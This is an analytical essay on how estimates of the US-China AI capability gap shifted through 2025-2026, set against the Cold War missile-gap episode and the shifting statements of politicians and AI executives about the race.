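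The gap did narrow on this measure. According to Rogelberg's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A lead of 300 points means winning about 85% of comparisons. Some press reports gave the American score of about 1,300 as the gap, which would mean the Chinese model won only about one comparison in 1,800. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) wrote that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from "17.5-31.6 percentage points", but those figures are in different units and can't be compared. Both mistakes make China's progress look faster than it was.

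Arena also measures less than most readers assume. Many everyday prompts aren't hard enough to separate the best models, and people may prefer an answer for its style. Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by 199 points in CAISI's evaluation, which uses a scale with nearly the same arithmetic. The two evaluations compare Opus 4.6 with different Chinese models, so the gaps aren't directly comparable, but a gap that is slight in casual use can be large on difficult work. Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a House committee in the week of the Stanford report that China's best models were still "several months or more" behind.

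Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, measured the gap using LiveBench, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers. The best Chinese model trailed the US by 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a news report of 23 July, attributed the narrowing to GLM-5.2. Mint reported that the gap fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

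These percentages at least have a real zero, since a model could get nothing right, but they shrink as the best models approach full marks. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading Anthropic model 83.4, so DeepSeek's model got 3% fewer marks. It lost 18.9 marks while the Anthropic model lost 16.6, a difference of 14%. A reader told that China's best model made 14% more errors would probably have felt differently about the same result. Neither percentage can be converted into months without a record of when American models passed 81.

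### The dispute over Kimi K3

The closest thing to a second DeepSeek moment came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. It ranked first on Arena's coding board and third on Artificial Analysis's index. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could bring China within "weeks" of the United States. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* reported the view that the model showed the limits of chip controls.

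*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, is the most careful public estimate of the gap between K3 and the best American models. The post distinguishes two measures that people usually conflate. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match today's best American model. The two are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady pace.

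| Gap | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, from the nearest American models | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Backward, from trend lines | Artificial Analysis index | 2.9 months |
| Backward, from the nearest American models | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward, from trend lines | ECI | 6.1 months |
| Forward, to match Claude Mythos Preview | ECI | about 8.6 to 11 months |

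The first and third rows are ranges because no American model had exactly K3's score. On the ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex, which was 5.3 months old, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.4 months old. Mythos Preview was a more powerful Anthropic model from April. The last row gives the time from its launch until Chinese models should reach its level if recent trends hold.

The estimate in the third row is more than three times the one in the first, for the same model and question. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions with software tools. The ECI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates good models from better ones. Scaling01 trusted the ECI more for that reason, but calculated K3's score from preliminary results, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On FrontierMath, a set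 of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks had the same selection problem. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the three, on only 12. Twenty-four tested agents or image handling, and none tested cyber skills.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, filled that gap on 23 July with their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, whereas the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test, on 41 known weaknesses in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so 20 times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gave the overall scores on that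 test as 32% for K3 and 76% for the American models.

K3's overall cyber rating rested on only one benchmark. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured what those models could do rather than what a customer could get from them. K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts and beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. The assessment therefore supports both the claim that China was well behind and the claim that it had improved quickly.

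The assessment also changed in retelling. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, told Froman (2026) that the two governments had found K3 closer to six months behind in cyber. The assessment gives scores but no estimate in months. McGuire himself estimated that China overall was 6 to 8 months behind, and he thought K3 showed that the country was "not falling further behind".

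### Unreleased models and copying

Most of these comparisons use models' release dates, but Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. In late 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argued that American companies often hold their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It added two months to the American lead for this reason, a figure based on the writer's judgment rather than a measurement. Scaling01 suspected that K3 looked close in July partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models, fearing how regulators would respond.

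If that is right, people inside the American laboratories had better information than the public. An Anthropic engineer who had used Mythos Preview since February had reason to think the lead was wide in months when newspapers were writing that it had vanished. She could have thought the gap was larger than any published estimate without distrusting those estimates.

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. 80,000 Hours reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The White House accused Moonshot of distillation and of using banned American chips in Thailand. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress.

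The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past. The institute estimated that distillation cuts this lead by 6.5 months, leaving a gap of 6.5 months, close to what the benchmarks show. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of months, so halving the lead is equivalent to cutting the advantage from 16-fold to 4-fold. Evidence on the scale of distillation is scarce, though, and the institute relied on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. ChinaTalk accepts the general picture but thinks China gains somewhat more from following, because data and techniques get cheaper once someone else has paid to develop them.

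A six-month gap is less frightening if the follower keeps up by copying the leader's models, because a follower who copies can stay close but will find it harder to overtake the leader. This gives two people who agree on the size of the gap another reason to disagree about the danger.

### Which months brought which news

In the last months of 2026 the reported trend reversed again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Washington had tightened rules on renting chips abroad and that American companies had made distillation harder. It also reported a forecast that the lag might grow to nine months. The article gave current scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Calculated Bloomberg's way, that is a shortfall of 28%, shortly after LiveBench had shown 3%.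 Part of the fall reflects new tests, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that somewhat lowered the Chinese models' relative standing.

The last column of the table gives the impression that each estimate would have made on someone who had followed the earlier ones.

| Date | Source and method | Result | China seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's tests of R1 | Level with o1 | Closer |
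| May 2025 | Recorded Future, industry review | 3 to 6 months | Slightly further |
| September 2025 | NIST, 19 benchmarks | Behind on almost all; no figure in months | Further |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Further |
| April 2026 | Stanford, Arena ratings | 39 points, or "2.7%" | Closer |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek on V4 | 3 to 6 months | Closer |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI, item response theory | About 8 months | Further |
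| By July 2026 | UK AISI, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 | Closer |
| July 2026 | scaling01 on Kimi K3, two indexes | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 4.4 to 5.3 | Closer |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, cyber tests of K3 | Well below the best US models | Further |
| 23 July 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench | 6%, from 9% | Closer |
| After September 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench | 3% | Closer |
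| Late 2026 | Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis index | 47 points against 65 | Further |
| Late 2026 | ChinaTalk, review of estimates | 6 to 7 months | Unchanged |

The most prominent news of a narrower gap between Chinese and American AI came in January 2025 and July 2026. Less prominent news came in February 2026, when Zhipu and Alibaba released new models and Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* put Chinese laboratories within three months of the top American models. News in April and September 2026 also suggested a narrower gap. In mid-September, a specialist quoted in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) called the gap "narrow and fragile". News in September 2025, in May 2026 and at the end of 2026 suggested a wider gap.

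The estimates in months moved much less than this suggests. Epoch's average was 7 months, CAISI's figure was 8, and the reviews of late 2026 put the gap at 6 or 7. Some of the narrowing in the first half of 2026 was probably real, since UK AISI also found it using its own measure. But assessments went from "effectively closed" in April to eight months in May within about two weeks, which is too fast for the gap itself to have changed that much. People whose sense of urgency followed the headlines would have seen it shift sharply that spring, though Epoch's estimates gave little reason for that.

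That makes May 2026 the most useful month for telling a ratchet from tracking. An official body published a precise, unfavourable figure for China just after a widely reported favourable one, and K3 was ten weeks away. July is harder to use because K3's best rankings and its poor cyber results came out within a week of each other. Whether a person became more worried that month or stayed calm may have depended on whether they had seen only the rankings or both results.

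## The missile gap as an earlier case

For about four years, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles or soon would, until satellite photographs showed that it had almost none. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from a British defence institute, found few meaningful parallels between DeepSeek's release and Sputnik, partly because China had not overtaken the United States in AI. The Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States in missiles either. The documents from before and after the photographs are now largely public, so they show what people did when a feared lead turned out not to exist.

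### Four years of forecasts

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October on the same type of rocket, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). On 7 November President Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed the *Gaither Report* (1957), written by a panel of scientists, executives and former officials. The report warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might leave America's bomber force "almost completely vulnerable", and called the next two years critical. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted it in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) and thought few documents had influenced American strategy as much.

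The council authorised the panel's work in April 1957, as part of a review of fallout shelters, according to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. That was before Sputnik, so the launch cannot explain why the panel existed. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, sat on the steering committee.

Before Sputnik, American intelligence agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of a CIA history, Garthoff writes that the agencies moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 in a "somewhat panicked reaction" to the satellite and the missile test. Their forecasts of how many missiles the Soviets would have were much less accurate.

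| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1963: 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA) or 700 (Air Force) | 209 when deployment levelled off in 1963–65 |
| June 1961, Air Force only | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place | 4 in 1961 |

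The first and fourth forecasts and all the actual numbers come from Garthoff, though some accounts date the forecast of 500 to August 1958. The February 1960 figures come from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a declassified estimate published by the Office of the Historian.

The agencies had very little information. In August 1960 they could not positively identify a single operational launching site, as they admitted in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They partly made up for this by reasoning about what Soviet planners would want, for example by calculating how many missiles it would take to destroy American bomber bases. Air Force intelligence believed that the Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority, and based its forecast on that belief. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that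 dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

The same facts could support opposite views. Soviet ICBM testing stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy took this as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force thought testing had gone well and deployment had begun. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate ICBM forecasts because they started from different assumptions.

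### The campaign and the correction

John F. Kennedy, then a senator, had used the phrase "missile gap" since 1958, and he and other Democrats made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), an intelligence official recalled newspapers reporting that the Soviet Union had hundreds of operational launchers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes suggested otherwise, but the administration could not cite them without exposing its spying. According to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, this was why Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate, let the charge stand. Voters were therefore responding to a claim they could not check.

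The correction came in stages. Wiesner told Kennedy after the election that the gap was a fiction. In February 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters much the same, which embarrassed Kennedy, who had just campaigned on the gap. TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap* treated the affair as the administration's first blunder. In June the intelligence agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 ICBMs, according to Gresham, a writer on military history.

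In September the agencies cut that estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Satellites had photographed more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had built only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and were waiting for a better one. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50 launchers. A month later McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a public speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones.

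### What happened to the missile program

The main American response to the Soviet ICBM was the Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that crews could launch from an underground silo within minutes. In February 1958, at the height of the fear, the Air Force asked for 400 Minutemen by mid-1964 (*ICBM Force Objectives*, 1958). The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* of September 1961 proposed 600 by mid-1964 and 1,000 by mid-1967, plus 656 Polaris missiles on submarines.

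His draft still assumed 25 to 50 Soviet launchers, so he had written it before fully absorbing the new estimate. But the correction did not change the totals. By the end of 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on alert, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. McNamara gave the same figure that September in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), along with 656 Polaris launchers.

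The build-up looks like a ratchet, but McNamara did restrain it. He refused the Air Force the 2,600 Minutemen it wanted by 1967, and he planned to cut annual spending on strategic forces from $9.3 billion in fiscal 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967. In November 1961 Kennedy's advisers welcomed this as a slowing of the build-up. But a government buys a missile once and then keeps it, as Taylor pointed out in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, so the force could keep growing while the budget fell.

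One explanation for the 1,000 missiles is bureaucratic momentum. 600 Minutemen were already on order when the September estimate arrived. Two years later Kermit Gordon, the budget director, suggested putting off the last 50. His *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* lists the arguments against his own idea, including that McNamara's number was already well below the Air Force's request and that the other service chiefs had agreed to it. Changing the number would have reopened that agreement.

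Domestic politics also mattered. Most of the officials who reviewed McNamara's plan in November 1961 thought the proposed forces were larger than military reasons alone could justify, particularly after the latest intelligence. But Taylor warned that many Americans thought security required "ever-increasing" missile forces, and that the administration might need a major effort to change their minds. Kennedy's campaign had encouraged that belief.

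McNamara himself argued for a margin. A new Minuteman took about 26 months from order to deployment, and he thought planners had to assume the "worst plausible case". Much of the requirement also did not depend on how many ICBMs the Soviets had. His target list for 1967 had 1,350 to 2,200 entries, and about 800 of them were cities, airfields, air defences, nuclear plants and naval bases. Finding fewer Soviet missiles shortened only the rest of the list.

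Later events seem to support him. American forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, and by 1971 the Soviet Union had the 1,450 launchers that the Air Force had predicted for 1966. But American missiles may have helped cause that build-up. Taylor's memorandum raised this possibility in 1961, and Garthoff criticises the estimators for almost never considering that Soviet plans might be a response to American ones.

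A wish for a margin explains why nobody proposed stopping at a few dozen missiles. Momentum and politics seem to explain the last few hundred, which Kennedy's own reviewers questioned, better than that wish does. President Johnson told a private gathering in 1967 that satellites had shown the earlier guesses to be far off, and that "we were building things we didn't need to build".

East Germany began building the Berlin Wall a month before the September estimate, and the Cuban missile crisis followed a year later. Americans had new reasons to fear the Soviet Union even as estimates of its missile count fell, so some of the remaining urgency may have come from higher stakes.

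### Students and advisers

Sputnik also changed American science. In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages, and 5,500 graduate fellowships. The National Science Foundation's budget more than doubled in a year. American universities awarded fewer than 9,000 doctorates in 1958 and more than 29,000 in 1970.

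Those extra doctorates are weak evidence that fear of the Soviet Union motivated students. The Act's fellowships paid the same amount whatever a student's reason for studying, and universities were also expanding to teach a much larger generation. The fellowships favoured future college teachers, so they did not lead mainly to state service. Some academics also disliked the political conditions. Harvard and Yale left the loan program because students had to swear that they did not support overthrowing the government, and Congress dropped that requirement in 1962.

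The growth also continued long after the missile gap estimate was corrected. Congress extended the Act in the 1960s, and many people who earned doctorates in 1970 had started graduate school after the correction. Fear of the Soviet Union helped create the funding, but students could use it without sharing that fear.

The clearest evidence about individuals comes from a few scientists who advised the government. Wiesner had helped write the alarming 1957 report. He became Kennedy's science adviser, and by March 1961 he was in meetings on the nuclear test-ban talks, as the Office of the Historian's *List of Documents* records. That November he questioned whether the United States needed Skybolt, a missile for its bombers, or a new sea-based medium-range missile when it already planned to have so many Polaris missiles.

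The physicist Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore nuclear-weapons laboratory and then ran the Pentagon's research from 1958 to 1961. In a 1964 *Scientific American* article, he and Wiesner argued that both superpowers were gaining military power while losing security, and that technology offered no solution. York's *Race to Oblivion* (1970) blamed American overreaction for much of the arms race, and he later led the American delegation at test-ban talks.

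Wiesner and York both had access to secret intelligence, and both came to favour restraint. But the 1961 correction can't have started Wiesner's change of mind, because he had already worked for the American delegation at a 1958 conference in Geneva on preventing surprise attack. Their 1964 argument, that more weapons would make both countries less safe, also didn't depend on which one was ahead. The corrected numbers probably strengthened their case for arms control, but they didn't persuade every informed scientist. Edward Teller, who succeeded York at Livermore, testified against the test-ban treaty in 1963.

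### How far the comparison with AI goes

After the missile gap estimate was corrected, institutions kept most of their plans, while some informed individuals changed their views. The size of a government program may therefore be a poor guide to researchers' motives. But historians remember the missile gap because the error was so large and the missiles stayed for so long. They would have written fewer books about a scare that ended with a program quietly shrinking, so relying on a famous case probably leads us to overestimate how often urgency outlasts its cause.

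The "bomber gap" just before the missile gap shows how one fear can replace another, though it isn't independent evidence because it involved the same agencies and the same rival. Analysts had forecast 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than about 150, apart from some 50 tankers. By the time the CIA had lowered that estimate in 1958, Garthoff writes, worry about missiles was already growing. Someone who asked Americans only about bombers would have concluded that the fear had passed.

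Missiles are also much easier to count than AI capability is to measure. Satellites can photograph launchers, and even Air Force intelligence partly accepted that evidence. In August 1960 it had forecast 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and after the photographs it forecast 250. No evaluation of a Chinese model has been as convincing. Estimates for V4 Pro alone ranged from two months to eight, so people who wanted to keep their earlier opinion could easily find a number to support it.

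Wiesner and York knew more than the public because they could see secret evidence about the Soviet Union. Researchers at American AI companies also have private information, but it is mostly about unreleased American models, and they can't learn from it what Chinese laboratories have yet to release.

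## What lab leaders and officials said as the estimates moved

Most people heard about the AI gap from politicians and chief executives, some of whom have been warning about China for years, rather than from CAISI or Epoch AI. The table compares what four of these politicians and executives and one company said at different dates.

| Speaker | Earlier statement | Later statement | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
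| David Sacks | January 2025: US leads by 3 to 6 months | June 2026: 6 to 9 months | Light regulation, both times |
| Donald Trump | January 2025: R1 is a "wake-up call" | 2026: US leads "by a lot" | Light regulation, both times |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025: V3 is close to US models 7 to 10 months older | July 2026: copying can bring China "within a few months" | Tight chip controls, both times |
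| Jensen Huang | September 2025: China is "nanoseconds behind" | November 2025: China "is going to win" | Freer chip sales, both times |
| OpenAI | 2017: China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | March 2025: China is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Government money, then a long list of policies |

### Sacks and Trump

David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when R1 came out. On 28 January 2025 he said the United States had "somewhere between a three and six month lead", according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He based this on the four months between o1 and R1. He said American companies had grown complacent and needed to concentrate on competing. He gave the same estimate that June and warned against excessive regulation, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White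 House then said he had meant only models. Chinese chips were still one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

By June 2026 Sacks had left the White House, and his estimate of the lead had grown from 4.5 to 7.5 months, taking the middle of each range. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in an interview that Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." He was arguing against a regulator that would approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs. He still described the lead as small and wanted the same policy. CAISI had published its 8-month figure the month before, so he may have been following the evaluations. In the bell-curve model with a standard deviation of 6 months, the change in his estimate cuts the risk of China finishing first from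 about 23% to 11%.

Higher stakes could explain this, and he described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". But he also complained of a "moral panic" about AI and saw very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Of the five speakers, he comes closest to the fixed-urgency pattern, because he gave figures that can be compared across the two dates, and the second was clearly larger.

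The administration's policy also came before the news about DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025, before Washington had noticed R1, Trump revoked a Biden order that required some developers to share safety-test results with the government. Transformer reports that Sacks later said R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind" the order.

Trump has never put the lead in months. A year after calling R1 a wake-up call, he claimed three times in nine days that America was ahead by "a lot" or "a tremendous amount". In *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, PolitiFact's Tuquero (2026) rated this half true because experts put China only months behind. That same month, his administration let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip, with a 25% tariff and a limit on volume. The sales might seem less dangerous to someone who believed the lead was wide, so Trump's view of the gap may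 have shaped chip policy. But Sacks had a separate reason for selling chips. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American hardware than push China to build its own.

Kimi K3 did not visibly change what Trump said. Eleven days after Moonshot announced the model, he told reporters that America was "leading now China substantially", according to IANS's *US ahead of China in AI* (2026). In August he said America was "way ahead", though he never wanted to "underestimate China" (Gulf News' *'Digital oil': US 'way ahead' of China in AI, Trump claims*). On 13 September he rejected calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Anews reported in *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that America led by a lot and would oppose global controls on AI, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super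 Intelligence’*.

Sacks and Trump both opposed regulation, Sacks on the grounds that the race was close and Trump while saying that America was far ahead. An evaluation that proved one of them wrong about the gap would not have given the other a reason to change his policy.

### Amodei and chip controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for tighter controls on chip exports a few weeks before the DeepSeek panic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in the last days of January 2025, he argued that V3 was a greater achievement than R1 and came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Sacks's estimate of 3 to 6 months, from the same week, doesn't contradict this, because Sacks compared R1 with o1 by release date, while Amodei compared V3 with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet by training date.

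Amodei thought V3's low cost was roughly what anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability fell about fourfold each year. He also thought V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models, which accounted for perhaps another factor of two in training cost, so it would be normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, which fits his statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". He wrote that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected saving.

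He nevertheless concluded that export controls had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a strong claim given that, by his own account, DeepSeek had done nothing unusual that week. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could too. This concerned him, but he thought people were "way overreacting". He also said Anthropic had been tracking DeepSeek for over a year. If so, January 2025 was a poor test of his reactions, because he had learned much less that month than the politicians had.

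Amodei's case for controls also doesn't depend much on the current gap. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that China and the United States would both have such AI if China could get that many chips, and that otherwise the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The argument may be right, but it leads to the same recommendation whatever CAISI or Epoch finds, because a narrow gap is a reason to tighten the controls and a wide gap is a sign that they work.

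He told ChinaTalk that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its own AI safe, but that if the two countries were level, neither would have a reason to stop. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down alone. He was sceptical that the two governments would cooperate, though he thought they should try.

A year later, he wrote in an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology* that America should "absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, as Quartz reported. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, about as far off as he had said in January 2025.

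Kimi K3 then drew Anthropic into a public dispute. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published a letter against such restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter noted how much of the internet and of the US military's software relies on open-source code. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and later OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

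Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement for Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent this, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

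Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, objected that Anthropic sells premium models to the American government and defense customers. The firm thought Anthropic's argument about China might be good American policy but was "not a safety argument", because it concerned which state held the capability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limits on chips and distillation, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which would also have helped Anthropic, so commercial interest doesn't explain all his positions.

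His position did shift in one respect. In July he wrote that testing would have to be global to work, and he thought limited cooperation with China on biological weapons might be possible. In September he called for AI companies to slow the pace of development, although America was nowhere near two years ahead. He had told ChinaTalk in 2025 that compelling evidence of danger might change what the two countries were willing to do. If such evidence changed his own mind, the size of America's lead had little to do with the shift.

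### Huang and OpenAI

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question. PC Gamer reported that he said on a podcast in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that American companies should "go compete" there. That autumn he boasted near the White House of Nvidia's plans to help America dominate AI. A week later he warned that China was within reach of the lead, according to Combs (2025) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*.

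On 5 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race". He complained that American states might bring in "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy for companies using Chinese chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Later that day he issued a statement that again described China as nanoseconds behind. No new evaluation had come out between the two statements. Fortune (2025) reported that in December he said Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in chips, but warned against complacency about Chinese manufacturing.

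Nolan (2025), also in *Fortune*, noted that Huang might have a vested interest. Huang had repeatedly asked Washington to relax restrictions on Nvidia's exports, according to the South China Morning Post, and argued that they were helping China develop its own technology. The argument still deserves consideration. When ChinaTalk's interviewer put a version of it to Amodei, he agreed that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest, which made the longer period "almost irrelevant". The disagreement is largely about when the contest will be decided, so a new estimate of the gap between today's models would not settle it.

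OpenAI has cited the threat from China for longer than the other companies in the table. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

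Altman's first response to R1 was mild: he called it "an impressive model", DIGIT reported. But in its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one supporting each proposal. OpenAI wanted faster data center construction, more government use of AI, and fewer copyright restrictions on training data.

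OpenAI's requests changed between 2017 and 2025, but this looks more like a response to its own needs than to news about China. It needed funding in 2017, and electricity, customers and text by 2025. In September 2026 Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, so OpenAI's leaders did not treat the rivalry as a reason to oppose every restraint.

### The analysts who doubted the Sputnik comparison

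Several analysts rejected or qualified the comparison with Sputnik soon after Andreessen made it. Huw Roberts, writing for RUSI, pointed out that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could copy the rest from its open models and apply them with far more computing power. He thought a genuine Sputnik moment could still come if Chinese companies made better use of AI across the economy until a productivity gap opened, or if Chinese scientists succeeded with a different kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain.

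Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave other reasons for rejecting the Sputnik comparison. The Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips. AI also advances through a long series of small improvements, so no single launch can settle the matter. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, he called R1 "not a Sputnik moment, yet", but still urged America to "double down" on AI infrastructure so that the next Chinese model would not become one.

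Froman's *DeepSeek* (2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 31 January, collected a range of views from the council's fellows. Michael Horowitz thought American companies were still ahead but that being first might not bring a lasting advantage. Rush Doshi divided commentators into "downplayers", who suspected DeepSeek of hiding chips, and "hypers", who thought US export controls had failed. He thought it was too early to weaken the controls. Two days earlier, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress.

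Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute, thought the market panic was "mostly a misunderstanding" but still changed his view of the gap. Goodrich (2025) says in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment* that American companies had believed they were two years ahead, but that the lead now seemed closer to three to six months. He warned that the statements from OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic after R1 might be self-interested. But Microsoft and Meta had not changed their spending plans, so the companies seemed to mean it when they said they still needed large numbers of chips.

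Sebastian Mallaby, one of the CFR fellows, also described a dinner he had with a group of machine-learning scientists on the day of the market fall. They were excited about DeepSeek's model. The academics among them had ideas that they couldn't afford to test, and hoped that cheaper methods would put them "back in the game". This was one dinner, and most of the guests worked at universities or start-ups. Still, it shows that some scientists saw a professional opportunity in news that politicians were treating as a national threat.

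### Who promoted the race, and why

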